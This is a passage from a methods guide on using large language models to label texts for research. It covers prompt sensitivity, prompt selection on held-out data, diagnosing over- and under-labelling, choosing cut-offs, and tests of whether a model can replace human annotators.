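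The average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the answers to the basic prompt was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The human figure mostly reflects the small number of answers rather than greater sensitivity to the prompt, since ten people will differ from another ten even when the instructions are identical. A trivial change to a conjunction already produced a divergence of 0.31 to 0.32 among people, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 among models.

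The standard deviation of divergence across variants was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the models' answers depended much more on which change the researchers made. On the offensiveness task, human divergence stayed between 0.29 and 0.35 for all nine variants, while model divergence ranged from 0.03 to 0.57. Some of the models' largest shifts occurred when the prompt offered a different number of labels.

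People did react to some changes. Replacing the emotion labels with synonyms raised people's divergence to 0.44, within the models' range of 0.35 to 0.48. Five of the nine variants had a statistically significant effect on people's offensiveness ratings, and three of nine had one on their emotion labels. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed label orders affect people less than models, but one variant of each kind still had a significant effect on people. The tests treat all answers as independent although each person labelled 20 texts, which probably makes some effects look more certain than they are.

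Reiter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with larger human samples. Across formats that didn't ask for confidence, the standard deviation of the share labelled offensive was 4.6 points for models and 3.3 for people. For hate speech, it was 5.1 for models and 2.7 for people. These comparisons are approximate because the human and model formats were not identical. Asking for both labels together lowered the share that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7.

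People are therefore sensitive to instructions too, though apparently less so than the models in these studies. A pilot with human labellers can reveal an unclear question, but researchers have to test the model itself to find out how a change of format affects its labels.

### Choosing a prompt without flattering the score

With so many possible formats, a researcher can keep changing the prompt until the score looks good. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the researcher tries each on the same 200 texts. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 points. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 85% on average by luck alone. The best of five would score about 83%. Real prompts tend to fail on the same texts, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the inflation still grows with the number of attempts.

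McLaren and colleagues recommend the standard remedy from machine learning, which is to choose the prompt on one set of texts and report its score on another. Combined with the advice of Reiter and colleagues to compare at least two formats, this leads to a workable procedure:

1. **Write three to five prompts before seeing any scores.** All should contain the same definition, evidence rule and rule for doubtful cases. One could give the codebook as people received it, another could split the judgement into two questions, and a third could add examples. A paraphrase of the first gives a rough paraphrase floor.
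2. **Decide how to choose between them.** A study of how common hate speech is might pick the prompt with the smallest prediction bias among those with an acceptable F1. A moderator might set a minimum precision and then maximise recall.
3. **Divide the human-labelled texts at random** into a development set and a test set, and take any examples for the prompt from a third set.
4. **Run every prompt on the development set** and apply the rule. If the leading prompts are too close to separate, the one nearest to the human instructions is the easiest to defend.
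5. **Freeze the prompt, model version and settings, then run the test set once.** Anyone who revises the prompt after seeing this result needs new test texts.

McLaren and colleagues suggest choosing the model first and testing examples only afterwards. This saves money, but it can eliminate a model that would have done well with examples. On the climate task, it would have eliminated DeepSeek R1, which scored 0.39 without examples but 0.68 with them. Losing DeepSeek R1 would not have mattered in this case, because Qwen 3 scored above 0.7 without examples. With only a few candidates, testing each model with and without examples is affordable and avoids the risk.

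They also consider a few hundred labelled texts usually enough to compare models. That may be enough to reject a bad prompt, but the test set has to be larger for a rare category, because recall is calculated only from the texts that belong to the category. A researcher who doesn't have enough labelled texts for both a development set and a test set can give the model the human codebook unchanged, make no choices based on scores, and use all the labelled texts as the test set.

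The published report should include the full text of every prompt tried, the exact model version, the sampling settings, the number of texts per request and the date. It should also give the share of positive labels under each prompt. If one defensible prompt yields 12% hate speech and another yields 19%, readers need both figures, even when the first prompt scored slightly better on the development set.

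## Finding and reducing over-labelling and under-labelling

The same model can label far too many texts with one prompt and far too few with another. Green, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance on complex social media*, tested GPT-4 on 560 comments in which users of YouTube and Twitter objected to what somebody else had posted. The model had to recognise seven tactics, among them insulting the other user ("ad hominem") and attacking the content of the user's comment ("content threat"). Human annotators had found 87 content threats. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall:

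| Prompt | Comments labelled "content threat" | Correct | Precision | Recall | Prediction bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of seven tactics | 11 | 7 | 0.64 | 0.08 | −14 points |
| Answer yes or no to each tactic | about 372 | 64 | 0.17 | 0.74 | +51 points |

With the yes/no prompt, GPT-4 judged each tactic separately from the other six and accepted many personal insults as attacks on content. The human labels total 647, more than one per comment, so the one-of-seven prompt, which allowed a single answer, had to miss at least 87 of them. The answer format may not explain the whole reversal, because only the yes/no prompt included examples and only the one-of-seven prompt asked for reasons.

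Whether a model over-labels or under-labels also depends on the category. In the same yes/no run, GPT-4 labelled about 83 comments as attempts to drive the other user away, where people found 40, but only about 53 as "moral corruption", where people found 60. The direction also varies between models. Llama-3 and Mistral tended to err in opposite directions on the same hate speech tests. Green and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which GPT-4 produced more false positives than false negatives across many social science tasks, but that average does not predict which error will be more common with a new category or prompt.

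### Reading too much into a text

The most detailed breakdown of false positives comes from biomedicine. Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, used two small models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, to find which biological processes a passage refers to. In 20 passages, the models produced 104 labels that the human annotation lacked. When the researchers reread the passages, they found that the text supported 18 of these labels and the human annotators had left them out. They sorted the other 86 by cause:

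| Cause | What happened | Errors | Share of the 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-generalised context | One observation or outcome counted as evidence of a whole process | 31 | 36% |
| Inferential overreach | The label depended on causal steps absent from the passage | 28 | 33% |
| Trigger word | A keyword suggested the label, as "testis" did for "male gonad development" | 11 | 13% |
| Wrong level of detail | The label was a broader or narrower version of the right one | 11 | 13% |
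| Different subject | The label belonged elsewhere, such as memory instead of learning | 5 | 6% |

Over-generalised context accounted for 29.8% of the 104 apparent errors, and inferential overreach for 26.9%. The paper calls these shares of the true errors, but 18 of the 104 were not errors. Of the remaining 86, more than two thirds went beyond what the passage supported, which makes the main finding stronger. Still, 20 passages are a small sample. The pipeline also matched the model's wording to an official list of processes by similarity, so the language model may not have caused every error.

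Models also label a text as an instance of a category when it is only about the same topic. For example, a post can discuss voting machines without spreading a rumour about them. Casanova and colleagues cite false positives from a 2026 study by Casanova and Alvarez of election rumours on Truth Social to illustrate how broadly related content can be mistaken for evidence that meets a stricter criterion. They do not give an error rate.

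*Don't Go to Extremes* (Zhang et al., 2024) reported over-labelling in hate speech detection. The models were over-sensitive to certain groups and topics and labelled harmless statements about them as implicit hate. The problem has not fully disappeared in newer models, since GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 heavily over-labelled the German comments about border control.

Trigger words can cause a false positive and a false negative in the same text. One comment told another user to "stfu and go away", then mentioned murder, crime and being called racist. People labelled it as an attempt to drive the user away. GPT-4 missed the acronym and labelled the comment a content threat, apparently because of the alarming words.

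### Missing what a text implies

GPT-4 also missed insults that depend on shared knowledge. It failed to recognise rows of clown and sheep emojis as insults. "Let's go Brandon" is a coded insult aimed at Joe Biden, but GPT-4 explained that the writer "seems to be cheering on or supporting someone named Brandon". Such explanations are useful clues to why the model mislabelled a text, but they aren't proof, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on its label.

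Missing context makes such cases harder. Green and colleagues did not have the comments that users were replying to, so it was sometimes unclear whether an insult was aimed at a person or a claim. In the toxicity experiments by Casanova and colleagues, the errors that models made with very low confidence came mostly from very short texts, with a median of 6 words against 22 elsewhere. Many were single words from game chat, such as "noob" or "bot", whose tone depends on the conversation around them. Missing context can lead to over-labelling or under-labelling, depending on how the model interprets the text without it.

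### Falling back on the convenient answer

The Bengali study by Pramanik and colleagues has the starkest figures on under-labelling. Its four chatbots missed an average of 79.9% of the comments that people had marked as hateful and 75.0% of those marked as sarcastic. The paper's tables need careful reading, because two of them have a column called "LLM Avg." that counts different things. In one it is the number of labels the models gave, and in the other it is the number of human-marked comments they missed. Together, the two columns give the full picture for the 500 comments:

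| | Hateful | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 46 | 35 |
| Marked by a model, on average | 14 | 13.5 |
| Marked by both | 9.25 | 8.75 |
| Marked by people but missed by the model | 36.75 | 26.25 |

About a third of the models' positive labels were therefore wrong as well, which can't be seen from totals alone. These models found only 20% of the comments that people marked, but dividing the totals, with 14 comments marked by a model and 46 by people, would give 30%.

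The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude marked 33 comments as sarcastic, close to the human total of 35, while Gemini marked 2. Claude labelled 231 comments as negative in sentiment, compared with 90 for people and between 19 and 29 for each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Given the same instructions, Claude heavily over-labelled negative sentiment and the other three models heavily under-labelled it.

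An easy fallback answer is a likely cause for those three. Both people and models had a rule to answer "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when a comment was unclear, but the models' prompt also included a request to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate". The models also received the comments as a file instead of one by one, and other experiments have found that batches can pull labels towards a single answer. But the study did not test the models without these instructions or on the same comments in English, so the separate effects of the fallback and the language remain unknown.

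Comparing the models with one another would not have revealed the problem. They agreed on "not sarcastic" about 96% of the time, but no comment was marked as sarcastic by all four, and their Fleiss' kappa was −0.001. Classifiers trained on such labels learn the same fault. For hate speech, they scored a macro-F1 of 0.48 to 0.49 against the human labels, and always answering "No" would have scored about 0.48.

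### Safety training and assigned identities

Pramanik and colleagues' results give reasons to doubt their suggestion that safety training makes models less likely to label a text hateful or sarcastic. Sarcasm is not a dangerous label, and the models also under-used harmless ones such as "technology", which they gave to 8 comments on average, compared with 20 for people. A fallback rule or weak Bengali would explain all these gaps.

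Safety training could also have the opposite effect and make a model quick to flag anything near a sensitive topic. Because it could explain both outcomes, it needs a direct test, such as comparing a model's labels on the same texts before and after safety training. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate safety constraints from lack of ability, because all their models had already been through instruction tuning. Safety training is a plausible cause of either error, but there isn't yet good evidence for the size of its effect.

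In a second Bengali study, *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) examined whether a model's labels depend on the identity that the prompt assigns to it. They collected 5,000 comments and tested 17 models, telling each model that it was, for example, a female or a male annotator while keeping the comment and the permitted labels the same. An unbiased model should give the same label under either identity. They report widespread inconsistency and strong sensitivity to the prompt, and larger models were not reliably more consistent.

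The paper describes its 21 identities as those mentioned in the comments, but the test assigns them to the labeller. It therefore shows that an assigned identity can alter labels, not that models over-label attacks on one religion and under-label attacks on another. To find that bias, a researcher has to compare errors across the groups the texts are about. Most of the 17 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also much less capable than current ones. The simplest way to keep an assigned identity from affecting labels is to leave it out of the prompt.

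### Finding the cause

A researcher should first look at the raw answers, because refusals and unreadable answers look like under-labelling if the program reading them counts them as "no". With the yes/no prompt, GPT-4 recognised 15 of 17 physical threats, but the newer GPT-4o recognised none. Green and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be over-specialised, but a simpler possibility is that the program failed to read its answers correctly. Counting refusals and unreadable answers separately takes a few minutes and can save days of work on the prompt.

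The next step is to compare the share of positive labels from the model and from people, first overall and then by topic, by source and by the group a text mentions. In this invented example, the overall bias is zero:

| Topic | Comments | Hateful according to people | Hateful according to the model | Prediction bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 200 | 40 | 70 | +15 points |
| Football | 300 | 45 | 15 | −10 points |
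| Everything else | 500 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A stricter prompt would wrongly label fewer comments about immigration as abusive, but it would probably miss even more of the abusive comments about football. The researcher needs to add an exception or a second question for immigration, and perhaps include some football slang in the prompt. Researchers should be cautious about small groups, because a few comments can create a large apparent bias.

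False positives and false negatives usually have different causes, so they should be read separately. A random sample of fifty of each is enough to find the main causes, since a cause behind one error in ten has only about a 0.5% chance of not appearing in the sample. Two readers can sort the errors independently, as two assistants did for *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts with moralising passages. They sorted every error that five models made in seven configurations on a small test set, including 729 false positives, into neutral, context-dependent and borderline cases. It also helps to record how many prompts or models produce the same error, because an error that occurs in every run more likely comes from the definition or the human label than from the wording of one prompt.

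Running a broader and a stricter version of the prompt helps separate the remaining causes. If a false positive disappears under the stricter prompt, the original rule was probably too loose. If it remains, a trigger word or a wrong human label is the more likely cause. A missed text that the broader prompt picks up was near the boundary, while one that no prompt picks up may depend on slang or context that the model lacks.

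Asking the model to explain the rule is less informative. Mamaev and colleagues asked Gemma and Qwen 50 questions about what the protest and assassination definitions required. The models answered 48 and 49 correctly, but both still gave some pairs of labels that could not both be right.

Finally, the human labels also need checking, because a model can seem biased when the labellers made mistakes or followed a different rule. In the biomedical study, 17% of the apparent false positives came from gaps in the human annotation. Correcting the labels can have only a small effect on the score. In *Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025), a legal expert reviewed privacy policies on which GPT-5 and the human labels disagreed, and changed a label only where the text clearly supported one reading. GPT-5's F1 rose by 0.021 on average, with a median change of zero. The largest gains were in categories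 with very few positive texts.

Reviewing only the disagreements favours the model, because the reviewer may find that the model was right after all but will never see the texts to which the model and the human labellers gave the same wrong label. The reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of texts on which they agreed, without knowing which label came from the model.

### What each remedy costs

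Almost every remedy for one kind of error risks more of the other:

| Cause | Remedy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger words | State an exception, such as quoting a slur to condemn it | The model excuses real abuse that resembles the exception |
| Related topic taken as an instance | Ask first about the topic, then about the hostility | A wrong "no" to either question loses the text |
| Inference beyond the text | Require evidence, or check each positive label again | Implied cases disappear |
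| Coded language or missing context | Explain the terms, or include the comment that the text answers | Innocent uses of the same terms get the label |
| Convenient fallback | Replace "if unclear, answer no" with a separate "unclear" answer | The model avoids cases it could have decided |
| Prompt and human labels follow different rules | Choose one rule and relabel where necessary | Relabelling to fit the model hides its errors |

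In Liu and colleagues' study, checking the first labels removed far more false labels for each true one lost when most of those labels were wrong. For biological processes, GPT-4o-mini reviewed the first list of labels in three steps, using a summary of the human guidelines in the last. Precision rose from 6.3% to 20.3%, while recall fell from 62.4% to 40.1%. For every 100 correct labels in the human annotation, the checks removed about 770 false labels and 22 true ones, or roughly 35 false labels for each true one. For symptoms and other physical abnormalities, where precision started at 53.0%, two checks removed only about 3.5 false labels for each true one.

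This exchange rate is a practical way to compare any two prompts. Suppose a stricter prompt removes *a* false positives and loses *b* true positives. If a false alarm costs *c*ᶠᵖ and a missed text costs *c*ᶠⁿ, the stricter prompt is better when

*a* × *c*ᶠᵖ > *b* × *c*ᶠⁿ.

In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, the strict prompt removed 70 false alarms but missed 30 more hateful comments. It is the better choice only if missing a hateful comment is less than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

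Offering an "unclear" or "none of these" option can lower recall if none of the texts call for it. When Green and colleagues added "No Match" to a prompt with seven tactics, recall fell for five of them and precision barely changed. The comments all seem to have contained some kind of objection, so "No Match" was probably never correct. The option makes more sense when some texts lack a necessary fact, as many of the protest reports did.

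### Choosing a cut-off

Graded answers let a researcher adjust the balance between over-labelling and under-labelling without rewriting the prompt. Liu and colleagues had the model grade each candidate label as stated in the passage, logically implied by it, plausible from background knowledge, or irrelevant. In preliminary tests, this separated relevant from irrelevant labels better than a yes/no question did. A researcher can keep only the first two grades for high precision, or add the third to miss as few relevant labels as possible.

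Numerical scores offer finer control. This invented table shows a model that has rated 1,000 comments from 0 to 100 for hatefulness, when people marked 100 of them as hateful:

| Label as hateful from | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | Cost if both errors are equally bad | Cost if a miss is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 120 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 130 | 160 |
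| 50 | 78 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 72 | 138 |
| 70 | 60 | 18 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 58 | 178 |
| 90 | 35 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 70 | 265 |

The best cut-off is 70 if the errors are equally bad and 50 if a miss is four times as bad. If the score were a true probability *p*, the researcher would not need the table. A positive label has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*ᶠᵖ and a negative one *p* × *c*ᶠⁿ, so the positive label is cheaper when

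*p* > *c*ᶠᵖ / (*c*ᶠᵖ + *c*ᶠⁿ).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, the cut-off should be 0.2, assuming the model's scores are true probabilities. They rarely are, so it is safer to choose the cut-off on the development set, as with the prompt.

Moving a cut-off cannot improve the order in which a model ranks the texts. A common measure of that order is the AUC, the chance that a random positive text gets a higher score than a random negative one. Across the nine models that Casanova and colleagues tested, adding each dataset's own definition slightly raised average accuracy but not the AUC, which went from 0.868 to 0.864. The definitions seem to have shifted the boundary more than they helped the models tell toxic texts from harmless ones. When a prompt mainly shifts the boundary, moving the cut-off might achieve much the same result.

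Asking the model how confident it is in its label is a weak substitute for asking for a graded judgement. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that confidence scores clustered in a narrow range however difficult the dataset was, so there are few useful places to set a cut-off. Confidence also stayed high when the prompt used the wrong definition for the dataset. It is better to ask for a rating on a scale with a description of each level, such as "mild insult" or "call for violence".

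If no cut-off gives acceptable errors in both directions, the model ranks the texts too poorly, and another model may do better. The gap between Claude and Gemini on sarcasm shows how much switching models can change the results. Researchers can also combine two models. Requiring both to give the positive label reduces false alarms but adds misses, while accepting it from either does the reverse. Combining models helps least when they mislabel the same texts, as the chatbots did with much of the Bengali hate speech.

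## Deciding whether a model can replace human labellers

Whether a model can replace human labellers depends on which labellers, because a model can do better than hurried crowd workers and still do worse than a trained team. In a 2023 study that set off much of the interest in using models as annotators, Gilardi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, stance, topic and frame. Trained research assistants supplied the reference labels. The model matched these labels about 25 percentage points more often than crowd workers did, and it cost less than $0.003 per label, about a thirtieth of the price of crowd work. The study could not show that the model was more accurate than the assistants, because their labels defined the right answer.

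The model had higher intercoder agreement than the assistants. *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of 91% to 97% for the model, 79% for the assistants and 56% for the crowd workers. But the human figures compare different people, while the model's figure compares repeated runs of one model, so a model that made the same mistakes every time would still score 100%.

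GPT-3.5 might also have seen some of the tweets during training. A follow-up, *Open-source LLMs for text annotation*, therefore added tweets from 2023, along with GPT-4 and two open models, and kept the same codebook.

### Fourteen political science studies

Nakamura and colleagues made a more demanding comparison in 2026 that treated nobody's labels as the truth. They chose 13 articles from three leading political science journals and added a study of climate change as a security threat, because they expected that such a specialised concept would be difficult for models. From each study they took one yes/no concept and a random sample of 100 texts. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, and three doctoral students in political science used the same codebooks to label all the texts. Each of 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts from one study.

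Every model except Mistral 7B agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, both in the seven tasks with higher human agreement and in the seven with lower. Agreement depended more on the task than on the labeller. The published agreement rates imply that the students disagreed on about 2 of 100 texts when they looked for negative campaigning, and on about 70 when they looked for emotive rhetoric.

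People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts. The researchers held out one student at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed:

| | Tasks with higher agreement | Tasks with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Models match the held-out student, other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match the held-out student, other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models, all three students agree | 0.075 | 0.085 |
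| Disagreement among models, students split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows give 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answer "yes". The value is 0 if all models agree and 0.5 if they divide evenly. A value of 0.25 corresponds to roughly an 11-to-2 split among 13 models, so most models still chose the same answer on a typical text that divided the students. Disagreement among models is a useful sign that a text is difficult, but a text can be difficult even when the models agree.

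Five specialists with doctorates labelled 20 texts each from the study of climate security or a study of fiscal policy. The texts were the ten per study on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least:

| Share of identical labels | Models agree most | Models agree least |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 93% | 60% |
| Students with one another | 93% | 60% |
| Specialists with models | 90% | 56% |
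| Specialists with crowd workers | 68% | 66% |

Experts could not label the difficult texts reliably. Their 60% is not far above the 50% that random guessing between two answers would give. The crowd workers did badly even on the easy texts, which suggests that inattention explains many of their errors. The samples are small, but these findings fit the main results.

Many of the disagreements came from the codebook. For a task about an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote clearer definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. This revision more than doubled alpha between the students and brought several models close to the same level. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions. The students' gain is hard to interpret, because they had helped write the new rules and already labelled the same texts. The models had neither advantage,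 so their improvement is better evidence that the codebook became clearer.

The three students wrote the paper, so they had an interest in the result. They also had no specialist knowledge of most of the topics and no training round. In three of the studies, however, they disagreed with the original annotators no more than with one another. A second weakness is that GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models tested, helped draft the codebooks. The researchers checked its drafts against the published articles, but a model's phrasing may still suit models better than people.

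They therefore repeated the comparison with three codebooks that other researchers had written. On nostalgic rhetoric, the original annotators had an alpha of 0.56 with one another, and GPT-5.5 had an alpha of 0.54 with them. On the 12-category Pakistan codebook, on which smaller open models had done poorly, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, compared with 0.46 for the students. The main result therefore doesn't depend on codebooks that a model helped to write, at least for the stronger models.

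### Spanish news and health websites

Bermejo and colleagues compared models with people a researcher might realistically hire. The texts were 210 Spanish news articles about a government programme that paid off the debts of town councils. The task was to list and count the municipalities in each article, decide whether it criticised the local government, and identify the source and target of the criticism. The researchers and an assistant agreed on reference answers. Four models from 2023 and 2024 and 146 students at a Spanish university answered the same questions. Each article received two sets of answers from each model and two from the students as a group.

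All four models beat the students on all five questions. The three stronger models also beat the better half of the students, and they generally did better on difficult articles than the students did on easy ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, cost $2.28 for the whole job.

The students were a weak benchmark, however. Each read only three articles, without training or feedback. Two students who read the same article gave the same answer about criticism only 58% of the time, while the first two expert readings matched on 91% of articles. The students had to pass attention checks and did better than chance, so they weren't clicking at random. The result is good evidence against hiring lightly instructed readers for this task, but it doesn't show that a model would beat a trained team.

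In health information, one model did well on some labels and failed completely on another. Landrove, Fernández-Pichel and Losada, in *On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation*, had GPT-4o-mini rate web pages that a search engine might return for a medical question. It graded each page from 0 to 2 for usefulness, support for the treatment and credibility. The table gives the range of Cohen's kappa with human labels over 32 versions of the prompt:

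| Label | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Support for the treatment | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Credibility | 0.00 | 0.04 |

People don't agree closely on credibility either, but an earlier study cited by Landrove and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.44 between human raters. In one case, people rated a page selling an ankle brace as having low credibility, while the model rated it highly. The prompt defined credibility partly as the rater's own opinion of a page's purpose and expertise, so much depended on the model's own concept of credibility.

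A small Llama model showed similar trends to GPT-4o-mini, which is a small model from 2024. A current model might do much better. Researchers should still test each label separately, because GPT-4o-mini agreed well with human labellers on usefulness but failed on credibility.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these comparisons establishes how well a model must perform to replace human labellers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes/no rule in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It compares the model with a member of a team of human labellers, and checks whether the model represents the rest of the team about as well as that member does.

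The test requires at least three people who have labelled the same random sample of texts. It has six steps:

1. **Leave out one person**, *j*.
2. **Score the model and that person on each text.** The score is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
3. **Count who did at least as well.** Let ρⱼᶠ be the share of texts on which the model's score equals or exceeds the person's, and ρⱼʰ the share on which the person's equals or exceeds the model's. A tie counts for both.
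4. **Allow a cost margin, ε.** The model is much cheaper, so it may be slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. **Test the difference.** The null hypothesis is that ρⱼᶠ ≤ ρⱼʰ − ε. For each text, let *d* be 1 if the person did better, −1 if the model did better and 0 for a tie. With *d̄* as the average, *s* as the standard deviation and *n* as the number of texts, the statistic is *t* = (*d̄* − ε)/(*s*/√*n*). A sufficiently negative value counts as a win for the model.
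6. **Repeat for every person, correct for multiple tests and compute the winning rate**, which is the share of people against whom the model wins. The model passes if this is at least 0.5.

The correction in step 6, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, limits the expected share of wins that are false. For three people and a 5% limit, it sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. The model wins every comparison up to the last one that meets its threshold.

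In this invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe are trained labellers, so the margin is 0.15. They and a model each label the same 100 comments as hateful or not. All three people agree on 70 comments, and the model's label differs from theirs on 14 of these. Ana disagrees with the other two on 5 comments, Ben on 10 and Chloe on 15. The model's label matches the majority's on 4, 7 and 12 of these, respectively.

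With three people and a yes/no label, only two kinds of comment affect how the model compares with the left-out person. The model does worse when it disagrees with all three people, and better when it agrees with the other two against the left-out person. All other comments are ties.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on which the person does better | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Comments on which the model does better | 4 | 7 | 12 |
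| ρᶠ (model at least as good) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ρʰ (person at least as good) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| *t* | −1.21 | −1.76 | −2.54 |
| p-value | 0.115 | 0.041 | 0.006 |
| Threshold after correction | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Model wins | No | No | Yes |

The winning rate is 1/3, so the model fails. Without the correction, it would also have won against Ben and passed with 2/3.

The margin matters even more. With the same labels, the model wins against none of the three annotators at a margin of 0.1 and against all three at 0.2. A win means only that the model's shortfall was probably smaller than the margin, and Ana, Ben and Chloe all did better than the model. A researcher therefore has to choose and justify the margin before seeing the results.

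### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets with six models: two versions of GPT-4o, two of Gemini 1.5, a small Llama model and a small Mistral model. The Llama and Mistral models could not process images, so only the other four were used for the image tasks. The results given here are for prompts without examples.

| Task | Labellers | Margin | Models that passed |
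|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot answers | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
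| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Star ratings of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions (images) | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of tangram shapes (images) | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

Eight of the ten datasets had at least one model that passed, but fewer than half of the individual attempts succeeded. With four labelled examples in the prompt, some models also passed on the summaries, bringing the total to nine datasets. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered performance.

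Results varied within datasets too. All the models that could process images passed on the colour of skin lesions but had trouble with their shape. On support for queer teenagers, all six models passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine criteria. These models are now well behind the leading ones, so their pass rates are a poor guide to what a researcher would find today, though the variation between labels is more likely to persist.

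### What the test can miss

A model can pass without finding a single case of a rare category. Suppose three people agree that 90 of 100 comments are not hateful and 4 are, and each person also labels 2 comments hateful that the other two do not. A model that always answers "not hateful" does worse than each person on 4 comments and better on 2. With a margin of 0.1, it still has a perfect winning rate against the three people.

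Similarly, experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral, the only model that passed on this criterion, also gave the top score most of the time. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each text by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that rare and common labels count equally. The model that never answers "hateful" would then fail. But weighting doesn't add information about rare labels, and the 50 to 100 texts that they usually consider enough may contain only a few hateful ones.

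The choice of human labellers can also decide the result. Noisy labellers usually make the test harder for the model to pass, because the rest of the team's labels give no clear signal. But a model that is much more consistent than the people can pass easily, and a researcher could exploit this by hiring poor labellers. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the people agree with each other and using a margin below 0.1 when that agreement is low.

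For subjective tasks, they suggest giving more weight to labellers whose views matter most, such as members of the group a comment targets. Otherwise, the test rewards a model for following the majority. When the score is the share of matching labels, a model that always gave the majority label would score at least as well as every person on every text.

### Do human labels deserve priority?

The test still treats the other labellers as the standard, which Nakamura and colleagues question. In their view, disagreement on the same texts points to ambiguity in the text or the codebook, so a researcher should not automatically count a mismatch as the model's error. They recommend reviewing the texts on which models disagree, improving the codebook, and giving the final estimate as a range that reflects any remaining ambiguity.

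Human labels can be wrong. Landrove and colleagues found that a human labeller had marked a page as not supporting the claim that cancer can be inherited, although the page listed cancer among inherited diseases. The model had labelled the page correctly, but a rule that always treats the human label as correct would have counted this as a model error.

The inference from shared disagreement to ambiguity is weaker, because a difficult text can still have one right answer. In the Spanish articles, a reader sometimes had to know whether a named politician belonged to the opposition, or whether "Barcelona" meant the city government or the province. Two readers or two models might well disagree about such questions, but looking up the politician's party would settle the first. The effect of the clearer codebook also shows that some apparent ambiguity disappears once the researcher decides how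 to label a case.

People and models can also make the same mistake. In the experiments with reassigned definitions, some models relied on a category's familiar name rather than its new definition. If people do the same and overlook an exclusion in the codebook, they will agree with the model on the wrong labels.

### Agreement without the right concept

Pita (2026) bases the opposing argument on that possibility. In *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, he argues that agreement shows a model is reliable but not that it measures the intended concept. He tested AMALIA, a nine-billion-parameter model that Portugal developed with public money, on 748 Reddit texts translated into European Portuguese. The concept was "authority", a category in a psychological theory of moral values. A text qualifies only if it takes a stance on obedience or order, or judges somebody as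 a holder of power. Mentioning a president or disagreeing with a policy is not enough.

Pita split the definition into separate yes/no questions, four of which decide the label:

- *D*: Does the text refer to an authority or the social order?
- *A*₁: Does it take a stance on obedience, deference or order?
- *A*₂: Does it judge the conduct or legitimacy of someone in power?
- *A*₃: Does it take a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values?

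The model answered each question separately, and a program combined the answers with a fixed rule: the text is about authority if (*D* and (*A*₁ or *A*₂)) or *A*₃. The "recovery gap" is the F1 with the whole codebook in one prompt minus the F1 from the combined answers. Pita set the thresholds in advance, counting a gap below 0.05 as closed and one of at least 0.10 as open.

| Model and language of instructions | F1, whole codebook | F1, combined answers | Recovery gap |
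|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA, English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

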